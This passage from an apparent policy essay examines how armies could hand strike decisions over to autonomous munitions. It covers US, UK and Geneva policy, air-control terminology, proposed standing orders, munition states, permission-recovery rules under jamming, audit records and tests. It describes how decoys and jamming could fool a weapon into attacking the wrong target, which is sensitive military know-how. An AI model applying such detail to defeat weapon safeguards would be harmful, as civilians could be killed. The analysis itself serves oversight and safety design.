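It is also unclear what counts as a constraint. Tan imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the drones may attack them one by one, even inside the original search area. That depends on what the commander intended. If the order was to attack the tanks while they were together, the drones have to stop or request instructions. If the order didn't mention this, the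 software may well treat every tank in the area as part of the original group.

The Directive also requires a screen and controls that clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the weapon's. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off. An operator should therefore know when control is passing to the weapon, although the Directive doesn't prescribe any wording to announce it.

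### A rewrite that was due in September 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the directive's 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

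The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI. It also calls for every AI system in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct them "as needed". It doesn't tell the Pentagon to require human approval of strikes, or to stop requiring human judgement.

Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with a munition that nobody can contact after launch. The Pentagon could reply that commanders monitor results across many launches and correct the settings before the next one, or that no correction is needed during a short flight. Either reading would allow such munitions. The annual review gives officials a chance to say which one they mean.

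Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets target dates of 7 January for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command. By Vincent's account, the one-page memo is about building and supplying drones cheaply and quickly, and doesn't change who approves strikes. The command could still affect the reviews indirectly, since it would presumably want many more weapons reviewed, and faster.

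### Britain's "human involvement"

British policy sounds stricter than American policy. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it opposed weapons that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", as Watts quotes it. That year's British air doctrine adds that the UK has no armed autonomous aircraft and "no intention of developing them".

"Involvement" is a broad word, however, and a weapon's lifecycle runs from design to disposal, so an engineer who chooses the training data is involved, as is an officer who sets the search area. The 2022 policy also allows people to exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand. It mentions defences against hypersonic missiles, which may have to fire faster than a person can react. Britain could therefore use a weapon that strikes without individual approval and still comply with its own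 policy, provided that people had been sufficiently involved in earlier decisions.

The statement about aircraft is narrower, but its meaning depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Watts notes that an earlier British definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent". By that definition, even Harpy would probably not be autonomous, because it only compares signals with a library. Britain has also ordered the Switchblade 300. Its manufacturer says operators must approve its strikes and can call off a strike if a civilian appears, but company officials have said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Requiring approval is therefore partly a choice, and a later government could reverse it.

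There are signs of pressure to drop individual approval of strikes. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that the new government "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI in the autumn of 2026. In November, Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, warned that British plans for autonomous targeting raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticised the Ministry of Defence for not recording civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether dropping individual approval had made strikes more dangerous.

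### From "negotiate" to "elaborate" in Geneva

No treaty yet specifies at what point a human must make the decision to strike. The Geneva group's drafts call for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area. These limits are close to the American rule about time and area, and to those the ICRC wants. Because the drafts set conditions for using autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, they would permit at least some strikes that nobody approves individually.

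Supporters of a treaty hoped to turn this work into binding law at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

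The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording was weakened on the last night of the conference. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

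The expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to write this instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Løvold thinks states serious about regulation will have to pursue it elsewhere.

Løvold's pessimism seems justified, since the countries that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a protocol in 2028. A non-binding text could still be useful if armies copied its limits into their own orders. For now, crews have to look to national policy and their orders to learn whether they may hand an attack over to a munition.

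### Who may approve the strike

Armed forces already have precise terms for passing on a decision to use force, most of which they developed for pilots and gunners. The first is *target engagement authority*, the authority to approve an attack on a target. In American practice, a senior commander holds this authority and can delegate it, often to a lower level for easy cases than for hard ones. For example, a company commander might be allowed to approve a strike on a truck in open country but need a general's approval to strike a building with families next door.

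This authority determines who may approve a strike, but not when the last decision is made. Suppose the general approves the building at noon and the drone reaches it at 12:25. If a bus has since stopped outside, the general's approval doesn't settle whether the drone crew should continue. They must still cancel the strike if it has become unlawful, because that duty applies to them too. But a general's approval could easily make a junior operator feel that the decision has already been made.

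Someone other than the person with this authority therefore often makes the last human decision. It may be a pilot, a gunner or a drone operator.

### "Cleared hot" and "cleared to engage"

Close air support is an attack from the air on enemies near friendly troops, so mistakes can easily kill the troops it is meant to help. A trained controller, usually on the ground with the troops, tells the pilot where the target and the friendly forces are. The pilot reads back the most important details. When the pilot reports starting the attack run, the controller either clears the attack or stops it.

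American and NATO forces use three types of control:

| Type | What the controller can see | What the controller clears | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Both the aircraft and the target | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 2 | Not the aircraft, the target or either, so the controller may rely on a scout or drone video | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 3 | Not necessarily either of them | Several attacks in one engagement, within set restrictions | "Cleared to engage" |

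"Cleared hot" gives the pilot permission to release a weapon on that run. The controller can still call "abort" until the weapon leaves the aircraft, and the pilot can decide not to release it. The pilot therefore usually makes the last human decision, a moment before release. As with Brimstone, someone may be able to steer a laser-guided bomb away after release.

A bomb still takes time to fall. Ignoring air resistance, one dropped from 6,000 metres needs:

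*√(2 × 6,000 m ÷ 9.8 m/s²) ≈ 35 seconds*

That is nearly as long as the 40-second flight in the earlier drone example. Pilots and controllers have managed this gap between the last decision and impact for decades by checking the surroundings before release.

Under Type 3 control, the controller might clear the pilot to attack the vehicles in a certain field for the next ten minutes, and only from the north. The pilot then chooses which vehicle to attack and when, and reports when the engagement starts and ends. The controller keeps listening and can stop the attack. A human still decides each weapon release, but that human is the pilot, who doesn't have to ask the controller again.

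Type 3 is the closest thing in existing procedure to launching a munition with a target type, an area and a time limit. But under Type 3, a pilot can notice that a school bus fits the controller's restrictions and leave it alone, whereas a munition would attack the bus if it matched the target profile. An army that used "cleared to engage" for munitions would be relying on a procedure that works partly because a human receives the order.

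"Cleared hot" is easier to apply to drones because it concerns one attack on one target. A drone operator could hear it, check the picture once more and lock on, where a pilot would release the weapon.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defenders often have too little time for a conversation about each target. Their commanders therefore set a standing rule for when crews may fire:

- Under *weapons hold*, crews may fire only in self-defence or when they receive a formal order.
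- Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, they may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.

A commander can set different rules for different kinds of target, such as "tight" for aeroplanes and "free" for small drones. Units may fire at an unidentified aircraft under "free" but not under "tight". The difference between confirmation and veto is similar. If the operator doesn't respond, a weapon that needs confirmation holds fire, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead with the attack.

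Choosing one of these settings is not a decision to attack a particular aircraft. Under "tight" and "free", the crew makes the last human decision each time they fire. Under "hold", a higher headquarters normally chooses the target, but the crew still has to carry out the order. If the crew switches the system to automatic, that becomes the last human decision unless somebody is watching and can stop the attack.

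The rules also depend on correct identification. "Weapons tight" would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile. Even "weapons hold" would have allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

Air defenders also have two different orders for stopping. After "cease fire", crews stop firing at a target but keep tracking it, and missiles already in the air may continue. After "hold fire", crews also destroy the missiles in flight if they can. This distinction would be worth copying for munitions, because a drone crew that hears "stop" needs to know whether to stop launching drones or also to call back the one that is 10 seconds from a truck.

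### The same words addressed to a munition

These procedures would put the last human decision in quite different places if a munition with no link took over from the pilot or gun crew:

| Instruction | Last human decision with a pilot or gun crew | Last human decision with a munition nobody can call back |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one target | When the pilot or crew fires | When an operator launches or locks the munition onto that target |
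| "Cleared hot" | When the pilot releases the weapon | When an operator launches or locks the munition onto that target |
| "Cleared to engage" | At each release | At activation, before the munition picks its targets |
| "Weapons hold", followed by an order to fire | When the crew fires | When an operator launches the munition at the target in the order |
| "Weapons tight" | At each firing | At activation, and the munition attacks what it classifies as hostile |
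| "Weapons free" | At each firing | At activation, and the munition attacks what it doesn't recognise as friendly |

"Weapons free" would be especially dangerous on the ground. In the earlier example of a search among 64 vehicles, the munition wrongly matched about one of the 60 civilian vehicles to its target profile. If it instead attacked anything it couldn't identify as friendly, all 60 could be targets, because civilian vehicles don't carry military transponders. The setting makes some sense in closed airspace during a missile attack, but hardly any on a road that civilians use.

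## How to specify the handover in orders and in the weapon

A munition has only the instructions people gave it beforehand, so an army that hands attacks over to munitions has to specify much more than it would for a pilot. It needs a standing order on when crews may hand over an attack, and a matching requirement for manufacturers on what the munition must do next. If the order limits permission to one minute but the munition can't apply that limit, it could still attack after the minute has passed.

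Armed forces already use some of the necessary parts, and researchers have proposed others. The sample order, weapon states and timings below illustrate how the parts could fit together; they are not any army's doctrine.

### What a person can leave to the weapon

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has suggested how much a weapon may do alone. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, proposed seven principles in a paper for the think tank CNAS. Four of them bear most directly on the handover:

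- Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone. This includes activating a weapon that picks its own targets.
- Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about how it performs, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
- Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone, within authorised limits on matters such as area and time.
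- Human supervision after that is optional, as long as the attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

Work defends optional supervision by citing the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions. Each can pick out an armoured vehicle and attack it within seconds, so supervising all of them would take 40 operators. Work also fears that requiring supervision in every case would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might harm more civilians.

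The example is convincing for submunitions, but we can infer little from it about a single drone with a 40-second approach and a pilot who is already watching. Work accepts that, when "feasible and valuable", designers can add points where a person checks progress and decides whether to continue.

If supervision is optional, the limits on the original permission matter more. LOCAAS, an American munition for hunting missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it. Leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially on longer missions or over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator confirm the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam.

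### A standing order for a drone crew

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study of human control for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, concludes that users of an autonomous weapon need reasonable certainty about its effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement over the attack. Human decisions at earlier stages, such as design, can't replace this. By that standard, the person who hands over should be looking at a current picture of the target.

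An order for a crew whose drone can lock onto a truck might answer six questions:

| Question | Sample rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hand over? | The pilot, after a second crew member agrees on the target and someone with target engagement authority approves it | The authority is existing practice, and the two-person rule is an illustration |
| What must they have seen? | The truck within the last five seconds, and the area that people or cars could cross before impact | Work proposes that operators know the target and surroundings, and the details are illustrations |
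| What do they say and do? | The pilot names the target, says "over to you" and presses a control that has no other use | The model is "cleared hot", and the new phrase is an illustration |
| What does the permission cover? | That truck only, inside a marked area | American policy requires limits on area, and the rest is an illustration |
| When does it lapse? | After 60 seconds, or once the truck leaves the area or is out of the drone's view for more than half a second | American policy requires a time limit, and the figures are illustrations |
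| Who may stop the attack? | Anyone in the crew, by saying "abort", without having to give a reason | "Abort" is existing practice, and extending it to the whole crew is an illustration |

The drone responds only to the control, so the spoken words are for the crew and the recording. They give the second crew member a last chance to object and make it harder to hand over by habit.

The weapon needs separate controls for tracking a target and attacking it. A pilot may want the software to keep the camera on a truck while the crew checks whether it is military. If a single switch starts both the tracking and the attack, the crew has to finish checking before the pilot can safely use the tracking. A phrase like "locked in" also fails to distinguish the two, because it could mean either that the drone is following the truck or that it is about to hit it.

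The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) already defines terms for handing over control. It distinguishes a "command entity", which is always a human with authority over the system, from a "control entity", which may be a human or software. Either can authorise a control entity to carry out commands, and can withdraw or transfer that authority.

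Read literally, this would let software pass its control on to other software. That may be harmless for navigation, but an order should forbid software from passing on permission to strike. If the enemy shoots down the first drone, a second drone shouldn't take over its target until a person has handed over control again. Programmes may depart from the guide's best practice if they record their reasons, so an army would need to put this ban in its own requirements.

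### Permissions written before the mission

A standing order of this kind assumes that somebody is watching when the attack starts. Weapons that will be out of contact for longer could follow an advance control directive, for which Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

1. a general description of the system, including its sensors, range and weaknesses;
2. the conditions it needs, such as terrain and weather;
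3. the types of mission the directive authorises, and their limits;
4. the legal and other rules that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks;
6. who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer's share;
7. safety procedures;
8. what to do with a damaged system;
9. what the system must record for later review.

The commander who prepares and signs the directive would need to know the system in detail, while more senior officers could work from a summary. Devitt argues that a signature has little value if the commander received only part of the relevant information, just as a patient can't properly consent to treatment based on misleading advice. The first directive for a weapon might take a lot of work, but an army could reuse and update it.

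Commanders need to understand what a sensor's confidence figure measures. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the image fits the software's model, so it could be just as high for a cardboard cut-out or, in fog, for some other vehicle. A directive that only sets a 95 per cent confidence threshold for attack therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

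The nine headings are deliberately general, and Devitt leaves the specific legal and ethical requirements to each country. The headings don't include a moment of handover or a rule for when permission ends. A directive would work better one level above the standing order. It could authorise attacks on trucks in a certain area that night, and the crew would still have to hand over each truck to the weapon.

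Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), proposes tying a weapon's permissions to areas on a map instead. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set what a weapon may do there and for how long. A highly rated weapon might attack on its own in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, but face tighter limits in a cell with a hospital. People would load the map before launch, so the weapon could change its behaviour at a cell boundary without a radio link. When the time for a cell ran out, the weapon would switch to its most restrictive mode.

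Armies already use timed zones and no-fire areas, so only the limit on autonomy is new. Each boundary would have a named author, a time and an expiry date, which would help an investigator. But a cell with no civilians at noon may have a bus in it ten minutes later. A weapon without satellite navigation may also drift over a boundary, although Carey would bar it from acting alone where its position is too uncertain.

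Carey thinks human approval of each attack can't be the main safeguard, because jamming cuts the link and operators can't keep up with the number of targets. This argument goes too far for a drone whose pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, but is more convincing for large swarms. The two methods also work well together, with the map setting the outer limits and the crew handing over individual targets inside them.

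### Six states for the munition

The weapon's requirement has to turn these permissions into behaviour. At the level of a procurement document, six states are probably enough:

| State | What the munition may do | What changes its state | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Fly within its area and look for targets | A possible match moves it to *propose*, or an operator's mark moves it to *hold* | It searches until its time runs out, then aborts |
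| Propose | Show an operator the object and its surroundings | The operator can reject the object or move the munition to *hold* | It goes back to searching |
| Hold | Follow the object without attacking it | A handover moves it to *authorised* | It holds until its time runs out, then aborts |
| Authorised | Approach and attack that object within the limits of the permission | A failed condition returns it to *hold*, and a stop command makes it abort | It continues until the permission lapses |
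| Committed | Complete the attack | Nothing, because it is too close to turn away | It makes no difference |
| Aborted | Leave for a designated area or make itself safe | Only a new activation | It stays aborted |

The move from *hold* to *authorised* is both the handover and the point of strike initiation. The last human decision can come later, as long as a stop command can still reach the weapon. *Committed* begins only when the weapon can no longer turn away by itself, which may be well after the link has failed. Manufacturers should have to state how far from the target the weapon reaches that point.

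Silence means "don't attack" in the first three states and "carry on" once a person has authorised the strike. Unlike a veto, this rule doesn't allow silence to lead to an attack that nobody approved. It also avoids making every attack depend on an unbroken link.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for a similar default in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Before an action with serious consequences, the weapon would pause for a set time and abort if it hadn't received authority. It would have only four options: act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. Software could move the weapon or collect more sensor data by itself, but a person would have to explicitly approve any attack near protected civilian infrastructure.

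Oktenli also wants a mechanism outside the AI to enforce the permission. An enemy who fools the image recognition might then make the AI propose the wrong truck, but couldn't make it authorise an attack. The requirement is sensible, though it doesn't help if the false image also fools the pilot.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its area than when it is armed and searching. They add that if an enemy can jam the link, users have to plan for losing supervision and rely more on other limits, such as restrictions on the type of target and a fail-safe.

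### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

The hardest change to specify is the return from *hold* to *authorised* after a failure. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its data link while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the target looks clear for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition may regain full permission at once.

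Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers use a similar idea in thermostats. A heater that switches on below 18 degrees and off above 20 won't keep clicking on and off when the room is at 19. For weapons, Oktenli's proposal has four parts:

1. People define what must be true for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. The conditions might cover the sensors, the target's identity, the munition's position, how recent the information is and whether an operator is available. Legal and military reviewers see them before the weapon enters service.
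2. If a required condition fails, the munition loses the permission at once. To regain it, the munition needs evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, fresh human input or some combination of these.
3. The recovered permission stays tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, navigation data, sensor image or software version changes before the attack, the old permission no longer counts.
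4. Testers attack the recovery process itself to see whether they can trick the munition into regaining permission too early.

A simple calculation shows why lasting evidence matters. Suppose the software checks its picture once a second, and interference produces a falsely clear picture 10 per cent of the time. If one clear picture restores permission, the chance that this happens within 30 seconds is:

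*1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%*

If the munition needs five clear pictures in a row, there are 26 possible runs of five in those 30 seconds. The chance of a false recovery is at most:

*26 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.03%*

The second figure holds only if each error is independent of the last. Fog can produce the same mistake for a minute, and a good decoy can look like the target for much longer than five seconds. This is why Oktenli's options include a second source and a person. For a munition that has lost its target near civilians, new human input is probably the only safe choice.

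Oktenli wants recovery times to vary by weapon. A defence against a mass attack might need to regain permission within moments, while a loitering munition near a village could wait. The rule is a proposal, but Oktenli considers it compatible with the Pentagon's requirement to end an attack or ask an operator when a weapon can't stay within its limits.

### Would jamming protect the enemy?

If an enemy knows that a weapon loses permission to attack when its information is bad, they could jam it constantly to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam anyway, and that leaving the weapon with full authority only "converts uncertainty into permission". A munition that has lost permission to attack could still navigate, follow the target, relay data or return. Alternatively, it might keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but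 need outside confirmation for others.

Oktenli adds that the opposite rule, under which a single moment without interference restores permission, would give the enemy a different advantage. The enemy could influence when the munition is allowed to attack by using short bursts of interference, which can be cheaper than constant jamming and harder to locate.

The reply shows that unrestricted permission is dangerous, but with restrictions, some enemy vehicles would survive because of jamming, since a drone that only follows a truck doesn't stop it. Jamming already brings down many Ukrainian drones, and commanders would be reluctant to give up more attacks.

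The enemy's protection depends mainly on which conditions the order makes compulsory. If the munition must have a working link throughout, a jammer near a truck protects the truck almost completely. If the munition only has to keep the truck in view, radio jamming alone gives no protection once the pilot has handed over, because jamming doesn't blind a camera. An army can therefore apply Oktenli's rule strictly to the target track and still attack through jamming.

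That choice is reasonable for a truck on an empty road, but not for a person. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons that target people are likely to need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances, because a person can surrender at any moment. Orders for attacks on people should therefore specify that losing the link is a failed condition and that the attack must then stop.

### A handover goes wrong, second by second

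Suppose a pilot hands over at 1,000 metres and the drone closes on a military truck at 25 metres per second. The link fails at 400 metres. The truck then stops behind some barns, and a farmer's truck of the same model drives out on the other side.

A loose specification allows the munition to destroy "the truck" and search for it again if it disappears. The strict specification uses the sample order and requires a new handover for any vehicle that appears after a break in tracking. The drone in this example cannot turn away once it is within 50 metres.

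| Time | Distance if the drone continues | What happens | Loose specification | Strict specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000 m | The pilot hands over | Authorised | Authorised for one truck for 60 seconds |
| 24 s | 400 m | The link fails | Authorised | Authorised, because the drone can still see the truck |
| 28 s | 300 m | The truck goes behind the barns | Flies to where it expects the truck | Moves to hold after half a second and breaks off |
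| 31 s | 225 m | The farmer's truck appears | Locks onto it | Treats it as a new object and stays in hold |
| 35 s | 125 m | The link returns for one second | Continues the attack | Stays in hold |
| 38 s | 50 m | The drone could no longer turn away | Committed | Stays in hold |
| 40 s | 0 m | – | Hits the farmer's truck | Stays in hold |
| 60 s | – | The permission expires | – | Aborts |

Under the loose specification, the last human decision comes at 24 seconds at the latest. With the signal delay from the earlier example, the pilot can't react to anything that happens after about 22 seconds. The software settles on the farmer's truck at 31 seconds, so its point of strike initiation comes after the last human decision. The pilot approved an attack, but no human decided to hit the truck that the drone destroyed.

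The link returned for only one second, which is too short for the pilot to receive a picture, understand it and send a command back. Software that counted this as full recovery would be treating a radio signal as human approval. If the link had returned for ten seconds while the drone was in hold, the crew could have looked at the new truck and either rejected it or started another handover.

The half-second limit is based on how far a truck moves in that time. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 7 metres, roughly its own length. The tracker should find it overlapping or right next to its last position, and another truck could hardly have taken its place. The three-second gap behind the barns is easily long enough for a swap. Even half a second might be too long in dense traffic, and a longer limit could be safe on an empty desert track.

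The strict specification also prevents correct strikes. Suppose that in 100 similar cases, the truck that comes out is the right one 80 times. The loose specification would hit 80 correct trucks and 20 wrong ones. The strict one would hit none of them unless the link came back for long enough. The 20 wrong strikes would be very hard to defend where the other trucks may be civilian, but an army might accept them in a convoy that contains only military vehicles. In that case, the crew should hand over the convoy as a group from the start, so that a person has made that choice.

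A crew can avoid some of these losses by looking further ahead. If the truck could pass barns or trees during the approach, the pilot can wait until it has passed them before handing over.

### Records that show who decided

After a strike like this, an investigator needs to know what the pilot approved and how long anyone could still have stopped the drone. According to Devitt, Australia already says it keeps an auditable trail of decisions for its weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a chain of records showing who authorised an attack and under which order or other legal instrument. If the link failed, the system would act on the last information it received, but only while that information remained valid.

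For a handover, the record could contain:

- the names of the people who approved the target and handed it over;
- the picture on the screen at the handover, with the target marked;
- the spoken words, the use of the control and the exact time of both;
- the limits of the permission, the munition's settings and its software version;
- every change of state that the munition reported, and the reason for it;
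- the last picture to reach the crew, and the last time a command could reach the munition;
- any stop command, and whether the munition confirmed it.

The pictures after the handover matter because a pilot may decide to let an attack continue without pressing anything, as in the cyclist example. The investigator can identify that decision only by checking what was on the screen while the pilot could still act.

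An attack drone usually destroys its own memory on impact, so the crew's equipment should keep the main record. This works fairly well for the last human decision, which always comes while the link still works. In the timeline, the crew's record would cover everything up to 24 seconds, but not the switch to the farmer's truck. An investigator could see the switch only in video from another drone or in a memory unit that survived. The enemy could also recover a surviving unit, as happened with the Russian drone's unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, so an army has good reason to encrypt it.

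In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Oktenli wants a record that nobody can secretly alter. It would show whether the sensors agreed, how probable a match was according to the software, what produced that result and whether it kept changing. Oktenli warns that even a perfect record can't prove the information was true. An enemy could feed false data into a system for weeks, and the system's records would still look orderly. Armies would therefore also have to check the data going into the weapon.

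Swarms make it harder to find where a human decided to strike. Oktenli describes swarms in which every drone must meet its own threshold before it attacks, swarms that succeed if enough drones get through, and swarms in which the other drones follow a leader. With a leader, a single handover or a single mistake may send 20 drones into an attack. Engineers and commanders choose the arrangement before the flight. Oktenli therefore proposes that the legal review of a new weapon identify where a human makes a judgement in each mode. An investigator is unlikely to find that point after an attack if the reviewers couldn't find it beforehand.

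### Tests that a bad handover should fail

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires operational tests of military AI. Testers must measure how often a system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds to its users. They must also evaluate how well people and the system work together, and include some test data that the developers have never seen. The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so a munition that relied on either would need other test procedures.

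A separate guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Oktenli thinks the Pentagon has most of what it needs but does not explicitly measure how a weapon's permission changes over time. Testers could plot the changes during an attack on the sensors or the link and compare them with what the order allows.

A 2018 presentation for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, lists hazards of unmanned systems that include lost communications, mistaken targets, enemy jamming and a system in an unknown state. Together with Oktenli's questions, these suggest several tests of a handover:

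| Test | The handover fails if |
|---|---|
| Cut the link at different distances | The munition does something the order doesn't allow, or the crew don't notice that they can no longer stop it |
| Hide the target and bring out a similar vehicle | The munition attacks the new vehicle without a new handover |
| Switch jamming on and off every few seconds | Permission returns during a short gap, or the munition keeps switching between hold and authorised |
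| Change the target track or software version after the handover | The old permission still works |
| Send a stop command just before the stated abort limit | The munition completes the attack |
| Ask the pilot during the approach what the drone may hit and how long they can still stop it | The pilot gets either answer wrong |

The last test is easy to leave out because the munition may work even when the pilot misunderstands it. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest using trials with people to measure whether users feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and information to decide well, and whether they afterwards consider the team's actions ethically right. Feeling in control is the weakest evidence of the three, since a pilot could feel in control when the link was already down.

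Van Diggelen and colleagues also invited eight soldiers to work with unarmed robots in a virtual search-and-rescue mission. Some soldiers said human control was important but shouldn't mean approving many of a robot's actions. The soldiers felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The group was small and nobody handled weapons, but the comments support a single clear handover and a screen that always shows the munition's state.

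The number of trials matters as well. If a munition never attacks the wrong truck in 20 independent tests, its true error rate could still be about 14 per cent:

*0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%*

A munition that erred 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 20 tests. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A crew could learn little from trials with two trucks on a dry road about how the munition would perform in a snowy village with six trucks.
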